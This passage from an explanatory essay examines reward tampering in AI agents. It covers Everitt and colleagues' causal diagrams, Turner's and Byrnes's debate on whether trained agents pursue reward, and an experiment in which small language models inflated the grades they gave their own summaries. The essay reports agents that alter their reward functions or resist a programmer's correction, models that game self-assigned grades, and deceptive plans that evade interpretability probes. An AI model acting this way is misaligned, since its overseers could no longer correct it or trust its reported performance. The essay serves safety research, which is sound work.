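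This remedy requires an accurate model. The essay replies that an agent with an inaccurate model has simpler problems, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer and shooting itself. But that kind of mistake harms the agent, which gives it a reason to improve its model. A mistake that makes the world look better than it is may do no obvious harm, so an agent could learn to recognize pistols and still be wrong about how well it is doing.

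### Removing the incentive to tamper

Everitt and colleagues asked which designs give an agent a reason to tamper. They distinguish tampering with the reward function, which is the program that turns information into a reward, from tampering with the information that the program receives. They define an agent as having an incentive to tamper if it can cause the change and the change increases its reward.

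Each design is represented as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if a path of arrows runs from one of its actions, through that thing, to its reward. Such a path doesn't guarantee that the incentive exists, so a diagram can show that a design is safe from a particular kind of tampering but not that it is unsafe.

Their running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes objects into a goal area. Its reward is the number of diamonds there minus the number of rocks. If the grid has two diamonds and three rocks, the agent can get a reward of 2 by pushing in only the diamonds. It could instead change the reward function to count each rock as +1 and push in the three rocks, for a reward of 3.

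The second plan looks better only if the agent judges it by the altered function. Everitt and colleagues discuss a design called current-RF optimization, in which the agent judges every plan by the reward function it has now. The plan to alter the function then scores −3, and the agent collects the diamonds. For similar reasons, many people would reject a pill that made them enjoy counting grains of sand, however happy it would make them.

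However, the programmers might later discover that they wanted rocks after all. An agent that evaluates their correction with its current reward function would count it as a loss and might try to prevent it. Everitt and colleagues regard blocking an update as another form of tampering, so current-RF optimization needs additional safeguards.

They conclude that a combination of design principles can remove both kinds of incentive, however capable the agent becomes. This assumes that the diagram includes every important path and that training produces an agent that follows the design. They say they do not address what happens if a trained network develops different goals.

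If the reward depends on the robot's predictions, the diagram has another path, which runs from what the robot chooses to look at, through its beliefs, to its reward. The diagram therefore cannot rule out an incentive to avoid unwelcome evidence, even if the robot cannot alter its sensor or its code.

### Does a trained agent pursue reward?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI safety researcher Alex Turner disputes the assumption that training on reward produces an agent that seeks reward. He argues that reward mainly changes the agent by strengthening the thoughts that led to it. When someone enjoys eating pizza with friends, those thoughts include "the pizza shop is nearby". Few of them are about reward, so the person learns to care about pizza and friends.

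Turner applies this to a robot that gets a reward whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The rewards strengthen its ability to spot rubbish and pick it up. Later the robot may work out that pressing a button delivers the reward directly. But pressing it would train the robot to press buttons, and less rubbish would reach the bin. A robot that cares about rubbish would therefore not press it.

Turner says an agent pursues reward itself only if it reliably chooses reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward. Getting high reward in training is not enough to show this. Similarly, evolution selected our ancestors for leaving descendants, yet most people don't try to have as many children as possible.

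In 2023, Turner added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy gradient methods, which adjust an agent's behaviour directly without using a world model to plan. Byrnes expects future AI to work more like the brain, with a world model and a learned value function that estimates how much reward a plan will bring. Training keeps adjusting that estimate towards the actual reward. Byrnes argues in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* that an agent trained this way for long enough will therefore find and exploit flaws in its reward function.

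The two arguments are compatible. Turner's robot may care about rubbish early in training, and further training may still bring its values closer to the reward. The order matters a great deal, because an agent that understands the process might avoid experiences that would change its values, as people do when they refuse to try cigarettes. Byrnes calls this deliberate incomplete exploration. It is good if the agent already has the values its programmers want, and bad otherwise.

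Language models also differ from Turner's robot because they learn about rewards from text before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen thoughts about reward that they already have. Turner has accepted this point and now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect it to arise by itself from ordinary training.

Another possibility is to build agents that treat a reward as evidence. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx distinguishes the reward signal from an underlying value that the agent tries to estimate. Other evidence can also change the estimate. For example, someone who wants a donut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories. Such an agent would have no reason to fake its reward, because doing so wouldn't change the underlying value. But it would have to start with the right idea of what the reward is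 evidence for, and nobody knows how to ensure that for a complicated goal.

### Language models that grade their own work

An agent's reward can become meaningless if training directly changes the judge that assigns it, whether or not the agent cares about reward. Africa and Ting tested this with language models that graded their own answers.

A short proof shows that if one action always earns the maximum reward, an agent does worse by choosing honest work that earns less on average, however much it values future reward. Suppose the maximum is 1, honest work never earns more than 0.8 on average, and each future step counts for 90% as much as the one before. Always taking the maximum is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, which adds up to 10. Doing one step of honest work first is worth at most 0.8 + 0.9 × 10, or 9.8. But the proof describes the best possible strategy for collecting reward, and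 training does not always find it.

In the experiment, two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, were trained to judge whether film reviews were positive, do single-digit arithmetic and summarise news articles in one sentence. Each training run lasted 500 rounds. In one condition, an outside score determined the reward. In another, the model also graded itself, but the grade had no effect on the reward. In the third, the model's own grade was the reward.

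The clearest failure was in summarization, where Llama learned to give its poor summaries excellent grades. When its own grade was the reward, the reward rose to about 0.95, but the outside score was only about 0.05. When the reward came from outside grading, the outside score was about 0.20.

Models also overrated their summaries when the grade did not affect their reward. The grade then exceeded the outside score by about 0.55 on average, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward. The difference, 0.37, is a better estimate than 0.92 of how much control over the reward added. Some of the 0.55 may not be overconfidence, because the outside score measured how many words a summary shared with a reference summary. A good summary in different words can score poorly, so a fair grade could be well above the score.

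The damage depended on the task. For film reviews, the gap was only about 0.20 when the grade was the reward. Mistral also inflated its grades on arithmetic but still got about 75% of the problems right. Africa and Ting suggest that models are more likely to inflate a grade when it is unclear what a good answer looks like. A simpler explanation is that the models could already do easy arithmetic. Once every grade is high, the reward no longer trains them to improve, but they needn't lose the skills they already have.

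Turner's argument covers this training method, but the result does not refute him. The models produced a grade in every round, so training could strengthen high grades directly, even if the models didn't understand that the grade was a reward, let alone pursue it. In the robot example, this corresponds to training that raises *r* by pushing *m* upwards, with *w* equal to 1.

Developers can also train a model on its own confidence, or reward it for agreeing with its own most common answer. Suppose a model answers a question 100 times and gives 60 correct answers and 40 different wrong ones. Rewarding the most common answer will make the correct one more likely, even though nobody has supplied the correct answer. But if 50 of the answers share the same mistake and 40 are correct, the reward will make that mistake more likely.

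A model could therefore improve at first, while its common answers are mostly right, and get worse later. We can't detect the decline from the model's agreement with itself or its confidence alone, because a model that gives the same answer to every question with complete certainty would score perfectly on both. We expect such training to work best when it is short, the model is already fairly good, and we use an outside test to decide when to stop.

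Africa and Ting propose separating the grade from the reward. In their experiment, this left little or no grade inflation for arithmetic and film reviews, but models still overrated their summaries considerably. They warn that this separation may not be enough for more capable models. A model that understands its situation might inflate its grades to influence whether people trust or deploy it, even if the grades don't affect its reward. Their experiment doesn't test this, and results from two small models trained for 500 rounds can't show how larger ones would behave.

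### Reading beliefs without corrupting them

The self-grading models show the danger of computing a reward from beliefs that the reward also trains. A reward might safely depend on beliefs if something else trained them.

Researchers have discussed this mostly in connection with interpretability, the attempt to understand a network from its internal activity. For example, developers could lower a model's reward whenever a probe, a small program that monitors the model's internal activity, detects signs of deception. The AI safety writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Zvi Mowshowitz warn against this because training would also favour deceptive thoughts that the probe cannot detect. Developers would then lose one of their best ways to notice a problem.

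Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training* (2026) agrees with them about language models but argues that the brain does something similar without the same failure. People feel bad when they believe a friend is suffering, even if the friend is far away, so the brain's reward must respond to beliefs. Byrnes thinks this works because the brain learns beliefs and desires separately. For example, hearing that Kampala is the capital of Uganda changes a person's beliefs but not their desires, while enjoying a new hobby makes them want to do it again.

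According to Byrnes, errors in predicting the world train beliefs, and reward trains desires. The reward can then depend on a belief without directly pushing it towards whatever feels best. Training beliefs on prediction errors corresponds to training *m* on later sensor readings. In a language model, the same network weights hold beliefs and tendencies to act, so a reward changes both.

Byrnes soon qualified this by noting that reward still affects which plans an agent repeats. If the agent happens on a deceptive plan that the probe misses, the plan will earn a reward and become more common. Reward could therefore select the plan, even though it would not create it by distorting the agent's beliefs. A reader suggested letting reward change only the parts of a network that hold desires. Nobody knows whether such parts exist in a language model, or whether engineers could create them without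 making the model less capable.

The evidence from pain also suggests that beliefs in the brain are less independent than this account requires. Jepma's volunteers learned more from outcomes that confirmed their expectations, so prediction errors corrected their beliefs unevenly. People can also choose what evidence they see. Someone who doesn't want to know how their investments are doing can stop checking, and their beliefs will stay pleasant without any direct influence from reward.

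Another way to protect a predictor is to let it learn only when good evidence is available. Byrnes suggests that the brain has a learned detector for the presence of other people. It updates only when a real face or voice is nearby, though it still responds to thoughts about people at other times. This could explain why most people do not gradually stop caring about absent friends.

But stopping the updates also preserves mistakes. If the thought of a spider alone causes fear, and nothing in the brain independently indicates that garden spiders are harmless, the fear may survive thousands of encounters. For the robot, *m* would stay at 1 because it no longer learns from the sensor. Less learning leaves early errors in place, although more learning brings an agent's values closer to a flawed reward. Byrnes admits he has no good solution to this tradeoff.

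### How far the comparison with the brain goes

A reward that takes an agent's predictions as input has the same basic structure as a hunger neuron that responds to the smell of food. In both, a fixed rule combines a learned prediction with independent evidence, and a false prediction lasts longer when that evidence is weak or rare. The brain therefore shows that a reward with learned input can still be useful.

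It does not show that every such system will be stable. Animals whose hunger disappeared at every promising smell would have starved, so natural selection had many generations to limit the influence of predictions and keep the signals that correct them. An engineer who picks a weight of 0.9 doesn't have that history to rely on. The brain's corrections also protect what mattered for survival rather than accuracy in general. Calories quickly correct a false expectation of food, but a person can fear harmless spiders for a lifetime.

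Engineers can leave out any channel from the learned model to the reward signal, an option evolution may not have had. A Reversi program has no equivalent of a placebo effect because its predictions never reach the code that counts the pieces. Language models also usually stop learning from rewards once training ends, whereas a brain keeps learning throughout life. In these respects, an AI's reward can be better protected than a person's.

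However, a capable agent can also affect its reward from outside. It might influence the sensor, the computer that runs the reward function or the people who give the ratings. Everitt and colleagues mention the hypothesis that social media algorithms already influence their users' emotions to get more "likes". An AI may also be able to change its own code more easily than a person could operate on their own brain. Leaving out the internal channel closes only one route to tampering, and it also gives up the protection an accurate model provides when something fools the sensor.

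Researchers could compare these risks by training small agents to clean simulated rooms. One group would get its reward from the sensor, another from a separate judge, and a third from both the sensor and its own predictions. In the third group, some of the models making those predictions would learn only from sensor readings, while others would be trained to raise the reward. Half the rooms would contain something that fools the sensor. The researchers would then score how clean each room really was, without using that score in training.

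If Byrnes is right, agents that learn their predictions only from evidence should clean better than the others in rooms with a misleading sensor, provided they have a second source of information. Agents that learn their predictions from reward should do worst everywhere. Letting the agents choose when to look at the sensor would be particularly useful. If those with accurate predictions gradually stopped checking dirty rooms, separating beliefs from reward would not be enough to keep the reward accurate.
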